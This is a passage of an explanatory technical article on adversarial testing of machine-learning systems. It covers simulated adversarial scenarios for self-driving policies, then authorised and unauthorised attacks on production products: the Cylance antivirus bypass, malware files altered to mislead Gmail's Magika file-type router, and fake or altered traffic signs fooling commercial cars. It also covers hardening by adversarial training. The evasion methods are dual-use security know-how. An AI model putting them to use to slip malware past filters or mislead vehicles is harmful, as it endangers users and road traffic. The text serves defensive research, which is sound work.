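An autonomous car can detect every sign and vehicle correctly and still crash because its software responds badly to another driver, for example by braking too late when a van cuts in. Testers look for such failures mainly in simulation, where they control the other road users and nobody gets hurt.

### Why developers don't wait for crashes

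In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate a low death rate. American traffic at the time caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than r, testers need enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

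n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

For the American rate, the requirement is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026, so even a large commercial fleet takes years to reach the lowest of these figures. Its software also changes over those years, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

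Nearly all of those miles are also uneventful. A simulator can instead start a few seconds before a possible conflict and run the scenario thousands of times, changing one detail each time.

### One search, step by step

Many searches follow the pattern of CAT, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023. They test a driving policy, the software that turns the current situation into steering, braking and acceleration. A typical round works as follows:

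1. The tester takes a recorded scene, such as nine seconds of real traffic from a public Waymo dataset, with a map and the position of every vehicle.
2. The search keeps the first second as recorded and picks one vehicle near the tested car. A model trained on ordinary driving proposes 32 ways in which that vehicle might continue.
3. The search compares these paths with the tested car's own paths in up to five earlier rounds. It chooses one that is both plausible and likely to cause a collision.
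4. The policy drives through the altered scene in closed loop, reacting to new information ten times a second.
5. The simulator records whether the car crashed, left the road or finished its route, and saves its path for the next round.

Step 3 balances how plausible a path is against how likely it is to cause a collision. Suppose path A has a plausibility of 0.20 and a 10% chance of causing a collision, path B has 0.05 and 80%, and path C has 0.001 and 100%. Multiplying the two gives 0.020, 0.040 and 0.001, so the search picks B. Path C scores lowest, even though it would certainly cause a collision, because hardly anyone drives that way.

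The search must also be limited to paths that a car could physically drive. A model trained on real driving rarely generates impossible paths, but some methods add explicit rules, such as a maximum curvature. Others pass each path through a simple model of how a car steers and accelerates.

In CAT, the other vehicle then follows its chosen path whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes early, the other vehicle doesn't respond, though a real driver might. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the other vehicle's path at every step, so that vehicle can adapt to what the tested car does.

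Pal and colleagues also explain why the measure of danger matters. A common one is time to collision, how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. A search that minimises it tends to send the other vehicle straight at the tested car's present position, often leaving no time to react. They instead aim the other vehicle at where the tested car will be slightly later, so that the conflict develops more gradually.

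Researchers tested two planners in 25 scenes in which an adversarial vehicle cut in and braked. In the same scenes without the adversary, the newer planner scored 84.7 out of 100 and the older one 80.5. With the adversary, the newer planner fell to 54.0 and the older one to 67.3, so a developer who relied on the ordinary score would have picked the planner that coped worse with the adversary.

Collisions for which the planner was at fault rose from 4% to 26% for the newer planner and to 23% for the older one. Those two final rates are close, so most of the gap in scores came from other things, such as driving dangerously close to the vehicle ahead. In the examples the team examined, neither planner tried to steer around the danger. Pal and colleagues picked the scenes by hand and say they can't rule out an unintended bias. The test also used only 25 scenes, which is too few for a firm ranking.

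### From a biased search to a crash rate

An adversarial search doesn't show how likely a crash is on real roads, but testers can correct for this if they know how much more common they made each dangerous event. They weight each crash by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of event x on real roads and q(x) is its probability in the test:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests, and cᵢ is 1 if test i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise.

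Suppose a sudden cut-in happens in one of every 100,000 encounters on real roads, and the tester makes it happen in one of every ten. Each crash after a cut-in is then given a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001, to correct for the added cut-ins. If 1,000 tests include 100 cut-ins and 40 of them end in crashes, the estimated rate is 40 × 0.0001/1,000, or four crashes per million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million encounters to produce 40 such crashes, 10,000 times as many as the biased test.

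In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the vehicles learned only from critical ones. The team then drove a real automated car on test tracks while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic. They reported that their method evaluated safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving, without biasing the estimate.

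The estimate's accuracy depends on p(x), which has to come from a model of ordinary traffic, and such a model has the least data on rare behaviour. If sudden cut-ins actually happen once in 20,000 encounters, the estimate in the example is five times too low, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. The test must also give every kind of crash some chance of happening, because a simulator without pedestrians, for example, will put the rate of pedestrian collisions at zero.

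The training methods below don't use these weights, so their crash rates, some above 80%, can't be converted into crashes per mile. The rates measure how often a policy crashed in deliberately difficult scenes.

### How failures become training data

When a search finds a scene in which the policy crashes, developers can add that scene to the training data. The policy typically learns by reinforcement learning. It drives through the scene and adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward, which rises with progress and falls with collisions or leaving the road. Developers then search for scenes in which the improved policy fails.

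This is a two-player game like the one in Spooner and Savani's market-making experiment:

max_θ min_ψ E[ J(π_θ, φ′) ]

The driving policy π has adjustable parameters θ, and the scene generator has parameters ψ. The altered scene is φ′, J is the policy's expected total reward in that scene, and E averages over scenes. Training adjusts θ to maximise the reward and ψ to minimise it. In practice, methods such as CAT choose the most dangerous of the paths the generator proposes, instead of retraining the generator for each new version of the policy.

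Followed literally, this objective favours crashes that no driver could avoid. Suppose a lorry swerves into the car from the next lane with no warning, and braking, steering away and carrying on all earn −10. The policy can't learn which action is better because all three earn the same reward. If steering away earned +5, the policy could learn to do that.

Unavoidable crashes can also make a policy overcautious. If no action during the attack can prevent the crash, the policy can do better only by keeping away from other traffic, for instance by crawling or stopping. It may then crash less often but fail to complete its routes.

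### AlignADV: solvable scenes at the right time

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents AlignADV, a method designed to avoid both problems. It requires that at least one possible policy could get through each scene safely. Nobody can try every policy, so the team checked this with a rule-based "expert" driver that knows in advance where all the other vehicles will go. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.

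The team then compared pairs of paths for the same vehicle, one that the expert could survive and one that it couldn't, and tuned the generator toward the first. If the expert failed on every path, the team favored those on which it got further. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1%. The scenes stayed almost as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds before and after tuning.

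The unsolvable paths that were removed made up only 4% of the paths, but they probably came up much more often than that in training, because the search picks the most dangerous of 32 candidates each time.

The expert is an imperfect test of whether a scene is solvable. It responds to danger by braking, or by accelerating if the threat comes from behind, and steers only to follow its lane. A scene that a driver could survive only by swerving would therefore count as unsolvable, and the tuned generator would produce fewer such scenes. The planners that Pal and colleagues examined had the same weakness as the expert. But the expert has information about the future, so it can solve some scenes that a car could not solve if it had to wait to see what the other driver does.

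The second part of AlignADV chooses which scenes to practise at each stage of training. A separate network predicts the policy's chance of success in each scene without running the simulation. Its inputs are the policy's responses to 149 standard situations, called a behavioural fingerprint, and the policy's intended actions at 20 moments from an earlier run of the same scene. Scenes are selected in proportion to their predicted chance of failure, so one with a 70% chance comes up seven times as often as one with a 10% chance. The predictions are updated every 25,000 simulation steps, so a scene appears less often once the policy handles it reliably.

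These predictions were right 73% of the time. Among the 10% of cases with the most confident predictions of failure, they were right 88.5% of the time. The fingerprint contributed little, since that figure was still 87.4% without it.

Mei and colleagues trained policies on 382 recorded scenes and tested them on 98 others, both unaltered and with an adversary. The table gives averages over several training runs.

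| Training | Crashes, normal | Route completed, normal | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial | Steps to below 16% crashes, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% | Never |
| CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% | 950,002 |
| Solvable scenes, random choice | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% | 692,842 |
| Solvable scenes, chosen by past results | 14.9% | 77.1% | 35.0% | 69.2% | 913,249 |
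| Full AlignADV | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% | 564,274 |

AlignADV reduced crashes in normal scenes by 26% compared with CAT. The policy also completed more of its routes, so the reduction didn't come from driving less. Choosing scenes by past results was no better than choosing at random, which supports the team's argument that past results go out of date as the policy changes. In adversarial scenes, however, the full method beat random choice by only about two points, and its own results varied by more than that between training runs.

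The headline saving of 40.6% in training steps reflects a drop from 950,002 to 564,274. It depends heavily on the 16% target, because CAT only just reached it, finishing at 15.95%. The saving was 30.9% for a similar target in adversarial scenes and 32.1% for completing 75% of the route in normal scenes. These figures exclude the preparation, in which the team ran the expert through thousands of altered scenes and used policies from earlier training to build the predictor. A developer who trains many policies could spread that work across them, but one who trains a single policy might save nothing.

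Even the best policy crashed in about one in eight ordinary nine-second scenes. The experiment provides evidence about training methods, but the policies are far from ready for real roads.

### Three methods from 2025

Three earlier methods differ mainly in where the dangerous behaviour comes from.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents SCENGE, which uses a language model to generate dangerous situations for the tested car. The model receives traffic rules, driving-test questions and descriptions of situations that commonly precede crashes, and might propose a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. SCENGE turns the proposed situation into a simulation, then adjusts the paths of four background vehicles to hem in the tested car and block its view. Adjusting six vehicles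 caused fewer collisions than adjusting four, possibly because the tested car drove more cautiously in the chaotic traffic.

*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) builds crash scenarios backwards from the collision. The method first picks the collision's time, angle and speed. A model trained on ordinary traffic then reconstructs a path the other vehicle could have taken to get there, and simple rules reject paths in which that vehicle turns too sharply or stands still most of the time. The method needs no recordings of real crashes.

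In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) do use real crashes. They extracted the movements of 385 road users from 144 scenes of surveillance video and trained a model to recognise unsafe behaviour. Their method takes the six candidate paths that come closest to the tested car and picks the one most similar to real unsafe driving. It can replace the selection rule in CAT or in SEAL, a related method whose adversary reacts to the tested car.

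Each team used its own measures, so the table allows comparison within a row but not between rows.

| Method | Result as a test | Result as training |
|---|---|---|
| SCENGE | 82.0% collisions, against 75.1% for the best rival | 3.1% collisions afterwards, against 4.3% |
| Adv-BMT | Adversary hit the tested car in 100% of scenes, against 58% | 9% collisions in normal scenes, against 10% for CAT |
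| RCG with SEAL | Policies succeeded in 39.1% of scenes, against 33.2% for SEAL alone | 42.8% success afterwards, against 39.8% |

SCENGE's published gain of 31.96% is a difference in percentage points from the average of five other methods, four of them much weaker than the fifth, ChatScene. Against ChatScene alone, the gain is 6.9 points. The 82% also depends on the three fairly simple driving policies tested. LMDrive, a driving system based on a language model, lost only about seven points on its 100-point driving score in SCENGE's scenes.

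Adv-BMT's 100% is nearly guaranteed because the method starts from a collision and builds the rest of the scene around it. Its adversaries also hit other traffic in 39% of scenes, more often than any rival method's, which makes the scenes less believable. Training with fixed scenes from Adv-BMT reduced collisions in normal traffic to 11%, compared with 14% for CAT. Most of that advantage disappeared when both methods adapted to the policy during training, and they tied at 22% even in scenes that Adv-BMT had generated.

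The crash-grounded method gives the most useful result, because its scenes were easier than SEAL's but trained better policies. The published 9.2% improvement is relative, and amounts to three or four percentage points in success rate. Almost all of it came from policies leaving the road less often, while crash rates hardly changed.

The same experiments show that training against overly aggressive opponents can make a policy leave the road more often. Policies trained without an adversary crashed in 39.0% of test scenes and left the road in 24.9%. Policies trained with CAT crashed in only 28.5% but left the road in 34.7%, so overall success rose by less than one percentage point. They had apparently learned to avoid other cars by swerving off the road. This supports Mei and colleagues' argument that the scenes that cause the most crashes aren't necessarily the best for training.

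### What Waymo has published

All these experiments used research policies and public data. Waymo has far more recorded driving and computing power, but it publishes less about its results.

Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, generates camera images and lidar readings. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large collection of videos. The company says this lets it simulate things its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

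Engineers can change the car's own actions in a scene, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. They can also move other road users, alter the road layout and traffic signals, or set the weather or time of day by describing it in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with lidar data. A version that needs less compute handles longer scenes, such as negotiating a narrow street.

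This description comes from the company, whose announcement supports it only with sample scenes. The announcement gives no figures on how often the driving software failed, how closely the generated lidar matches real readings, or whether improvements in simulation led to fewer incidents on the road. Accuracy is hardest to check for the strangest scenes because no recordings exist to compare them with. An outside tester could start with ordinary drives by having the model generate the second half of a recorded trip and comparing the result with the real sensor data.

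Real crashes are a firmer starting point for simulation. In 2021, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo ran the company's software in simulated reconstructions of past fatal crashes in its service area. Outsiders can compare a reconstruction with the original crash report, but the software and the study were Waymo's own. Crash records from public roads are easier to check independently than these simulations.

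### Unrealistic opponents and real roads

Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an adversary behaves realistically. The SCENGE team showed 40 videos of its scenes to 30 licensed drivers, who rated them 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.9 for danger. But the team reported no ratings for ordinary traffic or rival methods, so these drivers might have rated any simulated near-miss as plausible.

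Stoler and colleagues compared the adversaries' acceleration with that of real vehicles. On their scale, where 0 is a perfect match, the crash-grounded version of SEAL scored 0.117, SEAL alone 0.160 and CAT 0.291. However, the real vehicles were driving normally, and people about to cause a crash often drive differently. An adversary can match normal driving closely without reproducing the sudden braking or late swerves that occur in real accidents.

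Another problem is that simulation differs from real driving. The policy in AlignADV receives the positions of other vehicles directly, so the test can't find crashes in which the car fails to detect a vehicle and then reacts too late. Waymo's approach can include such failures because it generates sensor data, but errors in that data could create false failures or hide real ones.

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested two of their scenes with a real automated vehicle on a closed road, running each 15 times at reduced speed. In 11 runs of one scene, the vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstacle. In nine runs of the other, it didn't change course for a scooter during a left turn. The search can therefore find situations that a real vehicle also fails to handle, but the test doesn't show how often this happens, because the team tried only two scenes and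 didn't identify the vehicle.

They also tested whether training in simulation helps with real images. On 140 clips of real driving with hidden risks, the retrained policy's planned path was 21.7% closer to the one the human driver had taken. The clips were recordings, so the policy's choices couldn't change what happened, and a path closer to the human's doesn't necessarily avoid a crash.

A policy can also learn to handle one generator's patterns without becoming safer in general. The best evidence comes from Stoler and colleagues, who tested each policy on scenes from several generators. The table shows the share of scenes that each policy completed successfully. GOOSE, another generator, uses reinforcement learning to control the adversary.

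| Trained with | GOOSE scenes | CAT scenes | SEAL scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 41.0% | 31.5% | 31.2% |
| GOOSE | 36.3% | 25.7% | 26.2% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 39.2% | 34.0% | 35.8% |
| SEAL with RCG | 46.0% | 38.0% | 38.2% |

Training with GOOSE made policies worse even on GOOSE's own scenes. Training with CAT or SEAL improved results on the other's scenes but not on GOOSE's. Only the crash-grounded version beat training without an adversary on all three sets of scenes, although results varied by several points between training runs.

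This is encouraging, but all the generators altered scenes from the same Waymo dataset, and CAT, SEAL and the crash-grounded method choose from paths generated by the same kind of prediction model. A manoeuvre that such models never generate would be missing from both training and testing. A stricter test would use a generator built on different data and held back until training had finished.

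## Authorised tests of products in use

The driving policies in those simulated tests were research models. A finished product has parts that such models lack, such as rules that block certain files before a learned model reads them. Testers usually can't see these parts, so they attack the product from outside and record what it does.

Whether testers need permission depends on the product. Anyone can buy a car or an antivirus program and test it. An email service is shared, so a tester has to send malicious files through the system that protects other users. The researchers who tested Gmail got permission from Google's Gmail team in advance. Those who tested four commercial car models told the manufacturers their findings but do not mention getting permission beforehand.

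A bank's fraud or identity-check system is more like an email service, because false payments would pass through live accounts. The law requires some banks to undergo attack exercises, but the tests below cover only email, antivirus software and cars, so they provide no direct evidence about banks' models.

### Two tests from 2019

In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber showed how to get malware past Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. The network gave too much weight to certain pieces of text. Appending such text to a malicious file took little skill and left the program's behaviour unchanged, but the product then usually classified the file as harmless. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample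 of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% and says Cylance's internal tests found 50%.

Skylight's test was not authorised, and the company published its report without telling Cylance first (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*). Three days later, Cylance issued a patch that added checks for tampering, changed the model so that a few features could no longer dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said the flaw was fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on software flaws, expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular text but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for similar attacks. It advised customers to add another layer of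 detection.

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, drove a production car past printed speed-limit signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. Around 40% of the altered signs fooled the car's sign recognition, and did so on almost every lap. The team counted a sign as successful if the car read the false limit they had chosen. They also counted signs that unexpectedly froze the recognition system for about a minute.

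The 40% figure applies only to carefully selected signs. The team generated about 1,500 candidates, displayed them on a television screen and photographed them from many angles. They kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of views, then chose the final signs by hand. An attacker would probably select signs in the same way, so the figure is a reasonable guide to what a patient one could achieve. It gives little indication of how often an altered sign picked at random would fool the car.

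### Gmail's file router

Gmail scans attachments in stages, because its most thorough malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every file. A quick check first looks for signs of known malware. If it finds none, one or more programs identify the file's type and send the file to a scanner for that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs. One of these programs is Magika, an open-source neural network from Google. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Magika instead of the scanners behind it.

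Magika reads only the first 512 bytes of a file, 512 from the middle and the last 512. Google adopted it because it identified file types better than the older rules did. According to Google, the F1 score rose by 12%, and 11% more files reached the specialised AI document scanners. Magika's developers had said that they did not design it to withstand attacks, and they invited other researchers to look for adversarial examples. That was reasonable for a tool that labels files, but once Gmail used the labels to choose scanners, an attacker who could change a file's label could also control which scanner checked it.

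A PDF scanner can't catch a malicious PDF that the router sends to a different scanner. Suppose the PDF scanner catches 99% of malicious PDFs, while a scanner for another file type catches only 20% of them. If the router sends 1% of malicious PDFs to the other scanner, the two scanners together catch 98.2%. If an attacker can raise that share to 90%, the same scanners catch only 27.9%.

The test of Magika was white-box, because Gmail used the same model that Google had published. Nasr and colleagues first altered files without checking whether they would still open. They used 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised, and found that changing five bytes misled it 90% of the time.

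They then restricted the attack to bytes that a file does not need, such as those in comments, so that the file would keep its format and still work. This made the attack only a little harder. Across seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, changing 13 bytes was enough for a 90% success rate. With no limit on the number of changed bytes, the attack always succeeded. The team confirmed that the malware still worked in the files used in its Gmail demonstration, but did not confirm this for every format.

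The number of changed bytes shows how sensitive Magika is, but it is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Most common formats have room for more than 1,000 changes near the start of the file, so an attacker has little reason to stop at 13 changes.

Getting a malicious file through Gmail took more than misleading Magika. Gmail blocks Windows programs by their file extension, and it appears to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika's output. In the demonstration, the team got a malicious PDF through to a second account of their own only after removing its extension and also misleading older file-type checks. They had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect. A recipient might have trouble opening a file without an extension, although this one opened normally on a version of Linux.

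The 90% figure therefore overstates an attacker's chance of getting malware through Gmail, and the team gives no success rate for the whole pipeline. But the risk is higher than one would infer from Magika's accuracy of about 99% on ordinary files, because an attacker can cause errors deliberately.

### Five defences that fell short

Nasr and colleagues wanted to stop Magika from being the easiest part of the pipeline to attack, though they did not expect to make it impossible to fool. Google could start by running a private model in Gmail that differed from the published one, so that attackers would have to build substitute models and rely on their attacks transferring to the private one. The team assumed that an attacker knew the design and training method, and could collect similar files and train models. They tried five ways of making the private model different or more resistant.

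| Defence | Result against one substitute model | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the same design from a different random start | 35% success with ten changed bytes | Training more substitutes brought success close to that of a direct attack |
| Use a different network design | Lower success than with the same design | Substitutes with varied designs transferred better |
| Read different parts of the file | Much lower success | Many substitutes together raised success above 90% |
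| Alter the public model so that its gradients point elsewhere | Lower success | The attacker could train more models in the same way |
| Adversarial training | Resisted small changes | Larger changes succeeded almost every time, and accuracy fell |

In the first four cases, the attacker could make up for not having the private model by looking for changes that fooled many substitutes at once. When the secret was which parts of the file the model read, he could also send the model test files and use its responses to narrow down the possibilities, so he had fewer substitutes to train.

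Adversarial training was the only one of the five that substantially reduced accuracy. Training against changes of 10 bytes reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. The drop to 97% means 20,000 more misidentified files in every million, some of which would go to the wrong scanner even without an attack.

### A secret key

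The defence that Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes before the model reads them. It borrows from AES, a standard encryption algorithm that uses a secret key to mix data in 16-byte blocks over several rounds. The 1,536 bytes that Magika reads make 96 such blocks. The private model is trained to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. If an attacker trains a substitute with a different key, it learns a different relationship between bytes and file types, so changes that mislead the substitute usually fail against the private model.

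Full encryption would stop the attacker, but it would also make blocks that differ by a single bit look unrelated, so the model could no longer use their similarity. The deployed version applies only one round, which leaves enough of the pattern for the model to learn from. Identical blocks also always produce the same output, so a standard file header remains recognisable. Nasr and colleagues report that one round does not greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered files, while further rounds reduce it significantly. Scrambling adds less than a millionth of a second per file.

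Only the key and the trained private model have to stay secret. The team published the code for the defence.

Researchers tested the defence by training 512 substitute models with different keys and looking for changes that fooled all of them at once. This adaptive attack succeeded 20% of the time when it changed 50 bytes.

Still, the scrambling accounts for only part of the drop in attack success from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50, because the first figure is for an attacker who has the model and the second is for one who doesn't. Withholding the model had already reduced success to 35% at ten bytes for an attacker with one substitute model. A fairer comparison is between the scrambling and the other ways of making the private model different, which an attacker with enough computing power could largely overcome.

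An attacker could also exceed the 20% figure. One with room for 1,000 changes can make more than 50, and the team found that a large number of changes, even random ones, can still mislead the defended model. The attacker can also try several altered versions of a file. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 67% of the time.

Gmail also gives an attacker more feedback than a company's intrusion detector, because anyone can send a file to a second account of their own and see whether it arrives. Nasr and colleagues accept that an attacker could get past the defence by repeating this test with enough files, or by obtaining the key and the model. A mail provider could make repeated testing harder by limiting how many suspicious files an account can send.

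The team says that none of the attacks in the paper still works against Gmail. Most of the researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and the people who designed the defence also tested it. Their access let them find the weakness and fix it in the product, which outsiders could not have done alone. An attack by an independent team would be a stricter test of the fix.

### Sign recognition in commercial cars

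Outside researchers tested sign recognition in cars without access to the software, which manufacturers don't publish. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested attacks from earlier papers on four commercial vehicle models, in 30 combinations of vehicle and attack. In the original papers, the attacks had succeeded 51.6% of the time on average, mostly against research models. On the commercial vehicles, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two worked every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%.

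This average is too high for the 28 of 30 combinations in which the attack failed, and far too low for someone driving a vehicle on which an attack works every time. An attacker who knew which attacks worked would use only those, just as Morgulis and colleagues printed only their most promising signs.

Weak transfer probably explains part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67%. Ma and colleagues argue that older attacks, which alter a sign pixel by pixel, fit the substitute model too closely and lose much of their effect on other models. The commercial study also identifies memory for signs, which all but one of the vehicle models had, as one possible major cause.

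### What sign memory does to an attack

Once a system with sign memory has recognised a sign, it retains the sign until the car has passed it, even if the camera stops detecting it. This is useful because a roadside sign leaves the camera's view before the car reaches it. An attack could beat the trackers in the earlier driving experiments by hiding a sign for enough frames in a row, but with sign memory, a single detection early in the approach can defeat the attack.

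The study puts this into formulas. In a simplified version, the camera looks at the sign at n separate moments, and the moments are independent. If an attack hides a real sign with probability h at each moment, and a false sign fools the detector with probability a at each moment, then:

chance of hiding the sign throughout = hⁿ

chance of inventing a sign at least once = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

An attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each of 20 moments has only about a 12% chance of hiding it throughout, because 0.9²⁰ is 0.12. A false sign with a 10% chance of fooling the detector at each moment has about an 88% chance of fooling it at least once. The first attack would look nine times as effective as the second in a test that counts individual frames, but over the whole approach the second is about seven times as effective. The detector's frame-by-frame results therefore overstate the danger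 of hidden signs and understate the danger of false ones.

These figures assume that the moments are independent and that the system remembers a sign after one detection. Independence is as doubtful here as it was in the tracker simulation. If the outcome were the same at every moment, the overall rates would be 90% and 10%. A system might also wait for several detections in a row, as Apollo's tracker does. The table shows how much that requirement changes the results for the same two attacks.

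| Assumption | Hiding a sign, 90% at each moment | Inventing a sign, 10% at each moment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent moments, one detection is enough | 12% | 88% |
| Same outcome at every moment | 90% | 10% |
| Independent moments, four detections in a row needed | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The last row shows a trade-off. If the system must detect a sign more times before remembering it, false signs are much less likely to succeed, but real signs are easier to hide. A manufacturer could reduce both risks with a more accurate detector or an independent source, such as a map of speed limits.

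The results from the four vehicle models don't show how much the memory contributed. The model without it resisted every attack, though it should have been easier to fool if the memory were the main protection. Both successful attacks were against a vehicle that had the memory. The models also differ in their cameras and detectors, which could matter more than the memory. A better experiment would test the same car with the memory switched on and off, but this would probably need the manufacturer's help.

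### Invented signs on two production cars

Ma and colleagues later tested their graffiti-like false signs on production cars from two leading brands. They made the signs using open models, without access to the cars' software. The cars mistook a false sign for a real one in 97% of attempts, across two types of sign and several positions.

The team ran each scenario ten times and cleared the car's sign memory between runs. Otherwise, a car that had registered the false sign once might have kept displaying it, and one success could have counted as ten. In a test of a hidden sign, a car that still had the sign in memory from an earlier run would have appeared to resist the attack.

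The 97% figure is weak evidence that a false sign needs to succeed only briefly, because these pictures had already fooled a research detector in most individual frames and might have worked even on cars with no memory of earlier detections. The figure also doesn't show that commercial cars have become easier to fool since the study of four models, because the attacks were different and the second test covered only two cars. Together, the results show that the failure of older attacks was a poor guide to how well a newer one would work.

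An invented sign is also easier to deploy than an altered one, because the attacker doesn't have to touch a real sign and could put the picture on a billboard or the back of a vehicle. Road crews who inspect official signs for damage would not find it.

The danger depends on what the car does with the sign. A driver can ignore a false speed limit that the car only displays, but a car that adjusts its speed automatically could respond to a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway by braking in front of fast traffic. Ma and colleagues showed in road tests that production cars can accept an invented sign, but they measured the effect on braking only in simulation, so the road tests don't show how those cars would react.

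## Experiments that retrain models on the failures found

Adversarial training is the most common form of hardening, and several laboratory tests of fraud models and intrusion detectors included it. Most, like FraudBench, retested the model only with the attack that had supplied the training examples. Other experiments have examined whether the protection extends to different attacks and whether it lasts after the model is next updated.

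### What adversarial training minimises

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average error on the training data. Adversarial training reduces the average error that remains after an attacker has made the worst change he is allowed to make:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training example, y is its correct label, θ represents the model's parameters, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The loss L measures how wrong the model is. The inner part finds the change that maximizes the loss, E averages that maximum loss over the training data, and the outer part adjusts θ to minimize the average.

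Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on unaltered data and 0.9 after the worst changes, while model B has losses of 0.3 and 0.4. Ordinary training would favour A and adversarial training would favour B, which is why hardening often lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered data.

The objective covers only changes in S, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can make changes the developers left out. Developers also can't try every change in S, so they run an attack and train on the worst change it finds. If the attack is weak, it misses more damaging changes.

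Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish three ways of using such examples:

| Method | When the attack runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Throughout training, against the model as it currently stands | About 8 to 10 times that of ordinary training |
| Adversarial retraining | Once, against the finished model, which developers then train again on the original and altered data | One attack run and a second training run |
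| Adversarial fine-tuning | After some ordinary training, for a few final passes on altered data only | Lower than adversarial training, depending on the number of final passes |

Retraining also works for decision trees, which don't learn in repeated passes over the data. But the examples it uses expose the old model's weaknesses, and the retrained model may have new ones. Updating the examples throughout training keeps them matched to the model's current weaknesses. AlignADV does this by changing a driving policy's practice scenes during training.

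### Can cheap examples protect against realistic attacks?

All three methods need many adversarial examples, and realistic ones can be slow to generate. AIMED, an attack on malware detectors, rewrites a Windows program and runs it in an isolated machine to check that it still works, which took 45.3 seconds per example. PGD, which only changes the detector's input numbers, took 0.002 seconds. At those rates, 1,500 examples take about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD.

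Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether hardening models with unrealistic examples, which are easier to produce, also protects them against realistic attacks. They hardened some models with realistic examples and others with the same number of unrealistic ones, then tested them all against the realistic attack.

Training on PGD examples, which take little computation to generate, protected detectors of botnets (networks of infected machines under an attacker's control) against FENCE, a more realistic attack. FENCE preserves the links between traffic features, whereas every PGD example broke them. Before hardening, the detectors caught 0%, 71% and 85% of the flows FENCE had altered from three botnets. After adversarial training with either PGD or FENCE, they caught 100%, according to the paper's results table, though its text gives slightly lower figures.

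Training with PGD also reduced performance on ordinary traffic less than training with FENCE did. For one botnet, the ROC AUC was 80.0% before hardening, 78.8% after training with PGD and 71.9% after training with FENCE. The ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random malicious item as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50%.

The perfect scores should be treated with some caution because the results don't include false-alarm rates, and a detector that flags nearly everything would also catch every altered flow. One of the three detectors had a ROC AUC of only 63.5% on ordinary traffic. FENCE is realistic only in that its numbers satisfy the rules; nobody sent the corresponding packets.

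For malware, the examples that took little compute to generate were almost useless. The detector was a random forest, so the team built the PGD examples against a neural network. They also used MoEvA2, an evolutionary search similar to the one in TabularBench, with and without rules about which feature combinations are possible.

| Examples used for retraining | Accuracy on unaltered files | Malware caught after AIMED's changes |
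|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60% | 76.25% |
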